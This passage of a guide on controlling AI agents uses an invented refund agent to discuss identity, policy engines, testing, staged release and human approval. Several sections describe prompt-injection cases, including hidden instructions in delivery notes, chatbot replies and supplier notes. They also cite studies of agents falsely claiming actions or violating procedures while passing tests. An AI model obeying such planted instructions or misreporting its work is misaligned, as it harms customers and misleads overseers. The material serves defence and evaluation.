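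Raising the cap to $4,500 would clear the Christmas queue but increase the maximum loss to $9,000. If the retailer could also cut the stopping time to one hour, the maximum loss would fall to $4,500. Being able to stop the agent sooner therefore lets the retailer allow more refunds at busy times without risking a larger loss.

### Giving the agent an identity of its own

All these limits need to apply to a particular agent. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's password, the payment system cannot distinguish it from her, and it can do everything she can. IMDA recommends managing agents' identities much as companies manage those of their staff. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

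1. **Create a unique identity.** The agent's software holds a secret key and uses it to sign requests. Other systems check the signature, so another program can't pose as the agent without the key. The key should stay in the harness, where the model cannot read it or reveal it.
2. **Name someone responsible.** IMDA allows the identity to belong to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Here it belongs to the head of customer service.
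3. **Enter it in a central register.** One system issues every agent's identity and permissions, so the company can find agents that nobody uses any more and remove their access. IMDA calls the uncontrolled growth of agents "agent sprawl".
4. **Give it narrow permissions that expire.** The agent may read one customer's orders while her case is open. It loses that permission when the case closes, and it cannot pass the permission to another agent.
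5. **Keep its authority within the delegating person's.** An employee who cannot see payroll records should not be able to give an agent access to them. The system records who delegated what.

IMDA also recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts. The refund agent acts in two capacities. It reads the order on behalf of the customer, who may see only her own orders. It pays the refund on behalf of the retailer, because the customer has no right to make payments from the retailer's account. If the agent had only the authority of the head of customer service, a customer might persuade it to show her other people's orders. The agent therefore needs to use the right authority for each action and record which one it used.

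Much of the necessary technology already exists. Booth and colleagues list standards that NIST is considering for a demonstration project. OAuth, which MCP already uses, issues tokens that specify what a program may access. SPIFFE gives running software an identity that other systems can verify, and SCIM lets a company create, update and revoke identities across its systems. But Booth and colleagues leave many questions open, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to link an agent's action to the person who authorised it. The project would initially cover agents within enterprises and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources.

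The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November about NIST's next steps. NIST has also started a series of posts on the subject. In the August post, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. According to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, the post advises companies to check their existing identity systems first, because shared passwords, permanent tokens and overly broad roles will cause more trouble when agents act so quickly. In the October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) discusses the design of the systems that manage these identities. NIST plans to eventually publish a practice guide with example implementations. Until then, companies can use the existing standards but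 have to work out for themselves how they fit together.

### Agents with several users, and agents that create agents

IMDA identifies two weaknesses in current systems. Authorisation systems usually set permissions in advance, but an agent may need different ones as its task changes. Authentication systems usually assume that one person is behind each identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, similarly told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed access decisions than today's identity systems can reliably provide.

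Suppose the retailer's staff start using the refund agent in a shared chat that includes a supervisor, who is allowed to read fraud investigations, and a trainee, who isn't. If the agent holds both people's permissions, the trainee can use it to get a fraud file. If it holds only the permissions they share, it can't help the supervisor with fraud cases. The agent therefore has to handle each request with the permissions of the person who made it.

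The agent could still disclose information from its memory. If it read a fraud file for the supervisor in the morning, it could repeat the contents to the trainee in the afternoon, even though it can no longer open the file. Keeping a separate memory for each user would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sharing information between users when that is appropriate. Booth and colleagues also note that an agent may combine information from several sources into an answer that is more sensitive than any one of them. The system then has to decide whether the user may see that answer.

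Agents that create other agents cause different problems. Suppose the refund agent creates a helper to examine each photograph. If the helper uses the refund agent's identity, it can pay refunds even though it only needs to look at photographs, and nobody can tell from the log which agent acted. If every helper gets its own identity, the central system may have to issue and remove hundreds of identities a day. The system must also give each helper narrower permissions than the refund agent has, to satisfy the earlier invariant that authority must not grow when agents hand over work. When the retailer withdraws the refund agent's access, its helpers must lose theirs too.

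Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud have extended their identity systems to agents, and IMDA mentions that more standards are being developed. Most teams could avoid much of the difficulty by registering a few helper agents in advance, each with fixed permissions, instead of letting agents create new ones freely.

### Rules that software checks at run time

Many company rules are more complicated than a list of what an agent may do. A bank might forbid an agent from making large payments unless an officer approves, require a report after each one, and waive the report for certain customers. Joshi and colleagues propose a system called AgenticRei that expresses such rules in a form software can apply. It uses four kinds of rule:

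- A permission allows an action.
- A prohibition forbids one.
- An obligation creates a duty that follows from a permitted action.
- A dispensation releases the agent from an obligation.

Further rules determine which one takes priority when two conflict.

AgenticRei intercepts each tool call, and each message to another agent, before it takes effect. It reduces each one to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A logic engine outside the model then looks for matching rules and permits or blocks the action. AgenticRei also blocks the action if no rule covers it or if the engine fails. When a permitted action carries an obligation, AgenticRei notifies the agent, and a separate component tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

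In the researchers' payment example, a prohibition stops an agent from making high-value payments by itself, but approval from a named treasury authority overrides it. The approved payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation removes that obligation if the other party is legally exempt.

AgenticRei is partly a response to what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. A company approves an agent as a cautious pilot, then gradually raises its limits until it has far more power than anyone deliberately gave it. AgenticRei makes the limit part of the policy and records which version of the policy was in force for each decision, so the company can see when a limit changed. The company's own procedures still determine whether anyone has to approve the change.

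Joshi and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed on a single computer. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent sending the request to the engine and receiving the reply. The prototype simulated approval checks by matching the issuer's name against a trusted list, without verifying a digital signature. The researchers were still working to connect it to production agent software. The result suggests that such checks need not slow an agent noticeably, but the test didn't measure how many harmful actions they would prevent in a working company.

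AgenticRei does not protect the model's reasoning, so if a customer tricked the refund agent into paying a false $30 claim, the rules would permit the payment. It evaluates each action separately, so other software would have to supply the running total for each order. It can ensure that an obligation exists but not that the agent fulfils it. The paper's treasury rule checks who issued an approval but not which payment it was for, so a real system would have to prevent an agent from using an approval for a different payment.

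Writing the rules is also difficult because it requires knowledge of both governance and formal logic. The retailer could enforce its $100 limit with a few lines of ordinary code. A bank with many overlapping duties and exceptions would have more reason to use a system like this.

### Requiring outside evidence before an irreversible action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes instead that an agent should plan freely but have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It first has to collect evidence from independent sources. The proposal is based on how institutions treat doctors and financial officers. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning while she decides on a controlled drug, but the prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration.

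For the $250 coffee machine, an invented version would work like this:

1. The agent declares that it wants to refund $250 on this order. A central hub creates a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence required.
2. The payment provider confirms that the customer paid $250 and has not had a refund. The warehouse confirms that the machine came back broken, and an employee approves the payment. Each source signs its statement with its own secret key and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
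3. The agent delivers the statements to the hub. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure that nothing is missing and applies a fixed policy to the facts.
4. If the request passes, the hub pays the refund or gives the agent permission for this payment only. It adds the decision and the evidence to a log in which any change to an old entry invalidates the later ones.

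The agent cannot forge a statement because it doesn't have the sources' keys. The customer's line about employee 218 would therefore have no effect. The identifier also prevents the agent from reusing an approval for a different refund. As written, the treasury rule in AgenticRei does not prevent such reuse.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept with two worked examples. Before an agent can release software, the hub requires that the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code. Two people must have approved the change, with no comments unresolved, and a security scan must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. Before an agent can prescribe a drug, the hub requires a cleared interaction check, a valid licence and a patient aged at least 18, with further conditions for controlled substances and transferred patients. The paper does not measure how many errors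 the method prevents or how long the checks take.

The method depends heavily on its sources. The hub can confirm that the warehouse signed a statement, but not that the coffee machine is broken. A fact can also change between the check and the action. Short expiry times reduce this risk, and Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking again just before acting if the facts can change suddenly. An agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of actions that each satisfy the rules. The organisation also has to decide which actions need evidence and what the policy should require.

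This method would cost too much for most of the retailer's refunds. Returning a cracked $30 kettle to the warehouse, for example, might cost more than the refund. The evidence could be worth the expense for the 100 larger requests a day, especially those for expensive goods.

Salfeld-Nebgen argues that software that examines only tool calls cannot establish facts held elsewhere, such as whether a licence is valid. This limitation applies to a simple spending limit, but less to AgenticRei, which can consider approvals from outside authorities. The two proposals are compatible, and Salfeld-Nebgen recommends combining run-time rules for everyday actions with outside evidence for high-stakes ones.

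### The logging gap in the Model Context Protocol

To investigate a wrong refund, the retailer needs to trace it from the customer's message through the model's request to the payment. Many agents reach their tools through MCP, which Duraphe criticises in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026) for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. A company may discover only during an incident that it can't find out what an agent did or who authorised it. Duraphe does credit MCP's latest release with improving access control, since companies can now manage agents' access through the same identity provider they use for staff.

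That release came out on 28 July, two months before the criticism, and is still the current version. The Model Context Protocol project plans the next one for 30 March 2027. The current version contains a partial answer on tracing. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes standard names for the fields that carry a trace, the information that links records of the same operation. A company can use them to follow a tool call from the agent's application through the MCP server to any system the server contacts. Tools that support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can display the whole call as one sequence.

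The Model Context Protocol project's release announcement (2026) describes other changes that help with control. Requests sent over the web must now name the method and tool in a header, so a gateway can block or record a call without reading its full contents. The agent's software must also check which authorisation server sent a response before using it, which closes a weakness that attackers could exploit when the software confused one server with another.

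The same release deprecates MCP's Logging feature, so new software should not adopt it. The feature carries diagnostic messages from servers and was never a full audit trail, so deprecating it has a limited effect on auditing. It will keep working for at least twelve months, and the project recommends using OpenTelemetry instead for structured records.

Duraphe's criticism therefore still largely holds. The trace fields help a company connect records it already keeps, but they don't require a server to keep any, or to record who approved a payment. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* lists audit trails among the problems enterprises face, but describes enterprise readiness as the least defined of its four priorities. A newer roadmap from 22 August makes agent identity one of five priorities, according to WorkOS, which sells identity software.

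A connection standard can reasonably leave out detailed logging rules, because a payment needs a much fuller record than a weather forecast and the protocol's designers cannot know what every business will have to prove. Each company then has to decide what to log. The retailer's payment tool already records the amount, the limit in force and any approval. It should also record the agent's identity, the customer, the trace identifier and any requests it refuses. The retailer should store these records where the agent cannot change them.

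## Testing an agent before release and after every change

The limits on the refund agent protect the retailer only if its engineers have built them correctly, and they don't improve the model's judgement of a photograph. The team has to test both, and repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or data change, because a result applies only to the combination that produced it.

### What to test besides the final answer

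IMDA suggests testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors and unusual cases. Hostile input needs separate tests. The tests in this table are invented.

| Aspect | Test case | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A customer sends a genuine photograph of a cracked $30 kettle | Refunds $30 and closes the case |
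| Policy | A customer has a valid claim for $250 | Asks staff for approval and tells the customer to expect a wait |
| Tool use | The customer has bought the same kettle twice | Finds out which order she means before requesting a payment |
| Tool failure | The payment tool pays but its confirmation never arrives | Checks whether the payment went through before trying again |
| Hostile input | A delivery note tells the agent to list other customers' addresses | Ignores the note and continues with the claim |

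For more hostile test cases, a team can consult NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems that now covers agents. NIST released it on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

Some tests don't need the model. To test the $100 limit, for example, an engineer can send fixed requests straight to the payment tool. Such tests cost little to run and give the same result every time. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing components and their interactions this way, because developers currently concentrate on testing the whole agent.

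Many widely used agents lack thorough tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harnesses of 10 large open-source agents, especially the code that handles the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code. When the researchers inserted small faults into it, the tests caught an average of 34%, ranging from 4% to 71% across agents. The researchers then built a test generator that found 122 faults in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

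Data access also needs testing from several accounts. In a case from IMDA, the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those users weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those authorised users received. The retailer could log in as one customer and try to learn about another's order.

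IMDA recommends a test environment as close to real use as possible, but warns against giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. The retailer could use a copy of its payment system that moves no money. It should also make sure the copy is not connected to the real one.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring the path

Outcome scoring compares the final result with the right answer, such as a $30 refund on the correct order. It is simple and usually objective, but it misses anything the agent did wrong along the way. Path scoring examines the steps the agent took, so it can catch a skipped check or a false statement to a customer. However, it may penalise an agent for reaching the right result by a sensible route that the testers didn't expect, and it may pass an agent that follows every step but misjudges the photograph.

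Outcome scores can miss violations that an agent commits while completing a task. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect outcome score on a customer service benchmark. In 48 of them, the agent had violated at least one required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three newer models with simulated airline and retail customers. Depending on the model and the type of business, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes included a violation, such as describing a policy that didn't exist or claiming an action the agent hadn't taken.

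However, the researchers relied on GPT-5, one of the three models they tested, to identify most of these violations, and an AI judge can be consistent but still measure the wrong thing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared scoring methods on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. An AI judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the outcome score only 56.2% of the time.

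The judge did worst on the most serious errors. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, with or without the policy document. A judge based on a stronger model passed six without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. This suggests that Cao and colleagues' percentages could be too high, although they reviewed 131 cases by hand.

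A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one had happened. The rule works only if someone has already decided what each task calls for, which is possible for test cases but not for most live requests. It also doesn't check whether the agent changed the right record. The retailer could use fixed rules to check payments and access to data, use an AI judge for the tone and clarity of replies, and have staff review a sample of both.

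Im also tested added safeguards meant to check the evidence before each change, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs Im traced, the evidence summary given to these safeguards left out facts such as the order's status, so they rejected valid requests. A team therefore needs to test its safeguards on valid requests as well as forbidden ones.

### The Google and Singapore tests

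Google and three Singapore agencies (CSA, GovTech and IMDA) tested computer-use agents on possible public-sector tasks. According to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), the project began in August 2025 and ran for about four months. It covered three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

In the website tests, the testers planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text, and the agent found them. Planting faults is useful because the testers know in advance what the agent should find.

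For the chatbot tests, the agent had to enter prompts based on real attempts to defeat chatbots' safety rules. It did so with close to full accuracy across languages and formats, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. But the agent worked from screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately. Early tests also stopped because the model's own content filters blocked the harmful prompts the agent was supposed to enter.

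The social assistance tests gave the agent personal details that the application didn't need. In what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases", the agent included them anyway. The testers had recorded its reasoning at each step, which showed that it sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it was given. These are different mistakes, and the developers could write a more specific instruction for each. If the testers had scored only whether the agent completed the form, they might have missed the problem.

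The testers also adapted their attacks to each use. An agent that tests chatbots has to read their replies, so the testers considered a malicious chatbot that hides instructions in them. The agent sometimes followed such instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. IMDA and CSA give no failure rates, so the project is more useful as a source of test methods than as evidence of how often agents fail.

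### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the retailer runs 300 tests and the refund agent never shows one customer another's data. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

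At 1,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean up to 10 customers a day seeing someone else's data. If no test run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, or one request a day, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

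Requiring 3,000 runs without a failure is a strict standard. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.01% would still fail about a quarter of the time. The standard therefore makes sense for severe failures, but not for ordinary mistakes such as misjudging a photograph. For those, the team should estimate the failure rate. If 23 of 300 test requests go wrong, the estimate is 7.7%, and the true rate is probably between 5% and 11%.

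The calculation also assumes that each run provides new information, but running 30 test cases ten times each provides less information than running 300 different cases once. In Cao and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of individual runs. If its failures had been spread randomly, it would have succeeded in all four runs on 39% of tasks (0.79^4). The actual figure was 58%, because GPT-5 handled some tasks reliably and kept failing others. Repeating a case shows whether the agent handles that case consistently, but reveals little about cases the team left out. If every result depended entirely on the case, 30 cases without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below about 10%.

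Test cases must also resemble real use. In Im's runs without the added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones, so a team that tested only the retail tasks would have underestimated the risk for an airline. The same can happen within one business. If broken glassware makes up 5% of the retailer's requests and the agent misjudges 40% of those, it makes 20 mistakes a day that a test set with no glassware would not reveal.

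The retailer can reduce this problem by drawing its test cases at random from past requests. It should keep hostile cases separate, because attackers don't behave like a random sample of customers. If 300 different attacks fail, the team can't conclude that the next one has a 99% chance of failing.

### How teams test agents in practice

Few teams appear to test this thoroughly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions on live users. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human review, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fixed rules were the least common, although in Im's study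 a fixed rule was the most dependable way to catch forbidden changes.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not describe agent teams in general today. The reasons the teams gave will probably hold for longer. Experts have to write the test cases, which took some teams months, and teams may not learn the right answer until much later. For example, an AI agent's mistake in insurance might become apparent only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

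A more recent study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), looked for tests in the published code of 157 open-source agents. It found ordinary software tests in 87.3% of the projects and tests related to security or safety in 60.5%, but only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Some developers may run such tests privately, and the presence of a test doesn't prove that it works. Even so, the gap is worrying because outsiders can send text to many of these agents.

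### Setting release criteria and approving the release

A team should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and reporting each measure separately. With a single combined score, an agent that made a forbidden payment could still pass because its replies were polite and accurate.

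The retailer's invented criteria might be:

- The payment tool passes every test of its limits, and the tests catch every fault that engineers deliberately add to a copy of it.
- In 3,000 requests drawn at random from the past year, the agent never shows a customer someone else's data.
- The agent decides no more than 6% of those requests wrongly, and no more than 10% of any common type of claim.

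The head of customer service based her estimate of losses on an error rate of 7.7%. An error rate of 6% in 3,000 requests means the true rate is probably no higher than 7%, which leaves a small margin below her figure.

She should also approve the release, since she accepted the remaining risk. The engineers should give her every test result, including failed attempts, because an agent can pass by luck if the team keeps retesting it. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team repeated the set of 300 runs 20 times, making only trivial changes in between, the chance of at least one clean set would be 63%.

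### Releasing in stages, with a way back

IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually by limiting who uses it, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited all three when it introduced AI coding assistants. It gave its own staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the assistants couldn't connect to outside tools through MCP, and staff could use them only on systems that weren't critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access.

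GovTech used the first phase to build central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved MCP servers. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. It also adds MCP servers gradually, starting with the design tool Figma. GovTech changed some controls after the first phase. Users had to approve so many commands that GovTech let them choose a sandbox where the assistant could run some without asking. IMDA's account doesn't include error rates, so it is unclear how many problems the gradual release prevented.

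The retailer could use its hourly spending cap to limit the possible loss at each stage. The maximum loss again depends on staff stopping the agent's payments within two hours.

| Stage (invented) | Share of small refunds the agent pays by itself | Hourly cap | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: it drafts decisions and staff make the payments | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 5%, or 45 a day | $150 | $300 |
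| 3 | 50%, or 450 a day | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 4 | All 900 a day | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The first stage provides the best evidence about the agent's judgement, because it covers 3,000 real requests in three days. But if staff need three minutes to check each draft, checking them all will take 150 hours. Three days in March also won't include the kinds of claims that arrive after Christmas. At the second stage, the agent would take 67 days to pay 3,000 refunds, so that stage is more useful for finding faults in the live payment connection than for measuring rare failures. Monitoring has to continue at every stage, since some problems will appear only in real use.

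At each stage, the team also needs a way to withdraw the new release. For the first release, this means returning the work to staff. Later, the team can switch to the previous version if it has kept everything that version needs, including access to the old model. It should practise the switch before relying on it. Switching back doesn't recover refunds already paid or remove false information that the newer version saved in memory.

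### Why a change can undo earlier results

A change to any part of an agent can alter its behaviour, even if the new part is better in itself:

- **Model:** A new version might read photographs more accurately but be quicker to believe customers' stories. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break working agents, and one team they interviewed had to keep older models running alongside the new ones.
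- **Instructions:** A request for shorter replies could lead the agent to stop telling customers how to challenge a refusal.
- **Tools:** If the carrier starts writing dates with the day first, the agent may read 3 April as 4 March and refuse a valid claim as too late.
- **Memory:** The agent's behaviour can change without a new release, because it saves new information as it works.

IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review, such as model updates, changes in the business, declining performance and new regulations. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refining a prompt, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. A lighter review of prompt changes is reasonable because it saves managers' time, but the retailer should still rerun its standard tests after any change, since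 one new sentence in a prompt can affect every conversation. It should use IMDA's categories to decide who must approve the results.

The team can keep some of its earlier evidence. If only the model changes, tests of the payment tool's code remain valid because the tool enforces the $100 limit whatever the model requests. The team needs to rerun its tests of the agent's judgement and restart the count of clean runs. This is another practical advantage of structural controls, since a limit that exists only in the instructions would need thousands of new runs after each model update.

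### Recording which versions belong together

To repeat a test or return to an earlier release, the team has to know exactly which parts it used. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, proposes a detailed way to record this, based on long-established methods for managing software versions. It works like this:

1. Every part that affects the agent, such as a model, prompt, tool or policy, has its own record. A change creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact.
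2. A "release baseline" lists the exact revision of every part in a release. Nobody can edit the baseline after publishing it.
3. The system records which parts depend on which others.
4. When someone proposes a change, the software marks the changed part, then the parts that the change could affect, then the parts that depend on those, and continues until it finds nothing new. It never removes a mark and the number of parts is finite, so the process always ends.
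5. Records of what the agent does refer to the revisions that were in use at the time.

For the refund agent, a baseline would include the model version and its settings, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the harness code, the $100 limit and the retailer's terms on damaged goods. The retailer should store the test cases and the scoring method with the baseline. Otherwise, a score might improve only because somebody had changed the AI judge.

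Quessadda-Vial, who works at PwC, built a working version and tried it on 27 scenarios in each of three popular agent-building frameworks. It gave the expected result every time, but the rules and the expected results came from the same study, so this mainly shows that the software follows its own specification. Nine further cases measured the effects of a change in a system with 11 parts. Replacing the model affected five parts, while smaller changes affected two. In a separate system with 13 parts, checking only direct dependencies found six of the nine affected parts, and following the whole chain of dependencies found all nine.

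The method reduced the number of parts a person would have to inspect by 62% to 85%, but Quessadda-Vial didn't measure whether this saved any time. Nobody has yet validated the method in a large industrial system. The method also depends on complete records. If no one has recorded that a prompt was written for a particular model, the software won't mark the prompt when the model changes.

ACM doesn't yet cover managing long-term memory, which is a significant gap because memory can change daily between releases. If the retailer saved a copy of the agent's memory with each baseline, the copy would soon be out of date. For a refund agent, it would be simpler to delete the memory when each case closes and keep any facts that later cases need in the order database, where staff can check and correct them.

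## Human approval and monitoring while the agent works

Tests before release can't cover every request the refund agent will receive, so the retailer also needs people and software to watch it while it works. The most common safeguard is an approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts. But people can properly review only a limited number of actions, and several studies from 2026 found that they often approve actions they should have stopped.

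### Where to put the checkpoints

IMDA names four kinds of action that may need approval. The entries for the refund agent are invented.

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law | Paying more than $100 |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Paying any refund |
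| Unusual | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice the usual length | Paying a third claim from one address in a month |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen | Settling for a partial refund when the customer has asked to decide that herself |

Every refund falls in the second row, so the retailer has to rank irreversible actions by how much damage they could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that the software first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. For the refund agent, the software would block payments to a card that didn't pay for the order, allow ordinary refunds up to $100, and send the rest to staff, including any action that nobody anticipated.

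An approval can also cover more than one action. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts until the session ends. Users can permanently approve a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requires new approval. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a harmful instruction inside a command the user had approved months earlier.

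### How many requests staff can review

At three minutes each, approving all 1,000 requests would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time jobs. Approving only the 100 requests above $100 would take five hours.

To see what other thresholds would cost, suppose that 150 of the smaller requests are for more than $50 and average $70, and that 60 of the larger ones are for $200 or less and average $140. If the agent pays every request that doesn't need approval, the figures are:

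| Approval needed above | Requests reviewed a day | Review time | Paid without prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | 50 hours | $0 |
| $50 | 250 | 12.5 hours | $16,500 |
| $100 | 100 | 5 hours | $27,000 |
| $200 | 40 | 2 hours | $35,400 |

An employee can review 20 requests an hour. At the earlier error rate of 7.7%, about 1.5 of those would be wrong. If every error were an overpayment and the employee caught them all, an hour of review would save about $216 on requests between $100 and $200, $108 on those between $50 and $100, and $34 on those below $50. The last figure may not cover the employee's wages. A lower threshold also makes more customers wait, but it limits how much a dishonest customer can claim without review.

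For small refunds, staff could instead check a random sample after payment, which would take less time. Checking forty cases a day would take two hours. Staff couldn't stop those payments, but they could estimate how often the agent was wrong without delaying anyone. If the sample included refusals, they would also find some valid claims that the agent had rejected.

Reviewers may spend much less than three minutes on each decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. One group had to approve or reject each of its 18 actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, such as reading private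 messages. At that speed, the retailer's staff could approve all 1,000 refunds in just over two hours, and every refund would be recorded as approved by a person.

Yan also tested user-defined checkpoints. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Setting their own rules protected these users less than answering every prompt did, so a company shouldn't rely on user-defined checkpoints alone.

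### What an approval request should show

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. But a short request can easily leave out something the reviewer needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

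*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on harmful and legitimate requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
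| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

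A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-person study of a new way to present a web agent's work. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study by the same researchers, an agent reported adding three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the user believed it. An approval request should therefore take its facts from the system's records wherever possible, not from the agent's account of what it did.

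For the $250 coffee machine, a good request might contain:

- the proposed payment of $250 to the card that paid for the order
- the reason it needs approval, which is the $100 limit
- the price paid and any earlier refunds, taken from the payment system
- the customer's photograph
- a note that the warehouse has not yet received the machine
- a warning that the customer's message mentions an approval by employee 218, but that the approval system has no record of one

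The employee should be able to approve, refuse or ask the customer for more evidence. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the reviewer can decide.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many prompts or warnings. The two are hard to separate, because a reviewer who has approved 50 correct refunds may check the next one less carefully out of trust, fatigue or both.

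The largest controlled test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is about the company's coding agent. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test measured. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

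Anthropic sells the automated check it compared with human review, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk and may have been less careful than real developers. But real users also approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. In the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

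Some people stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

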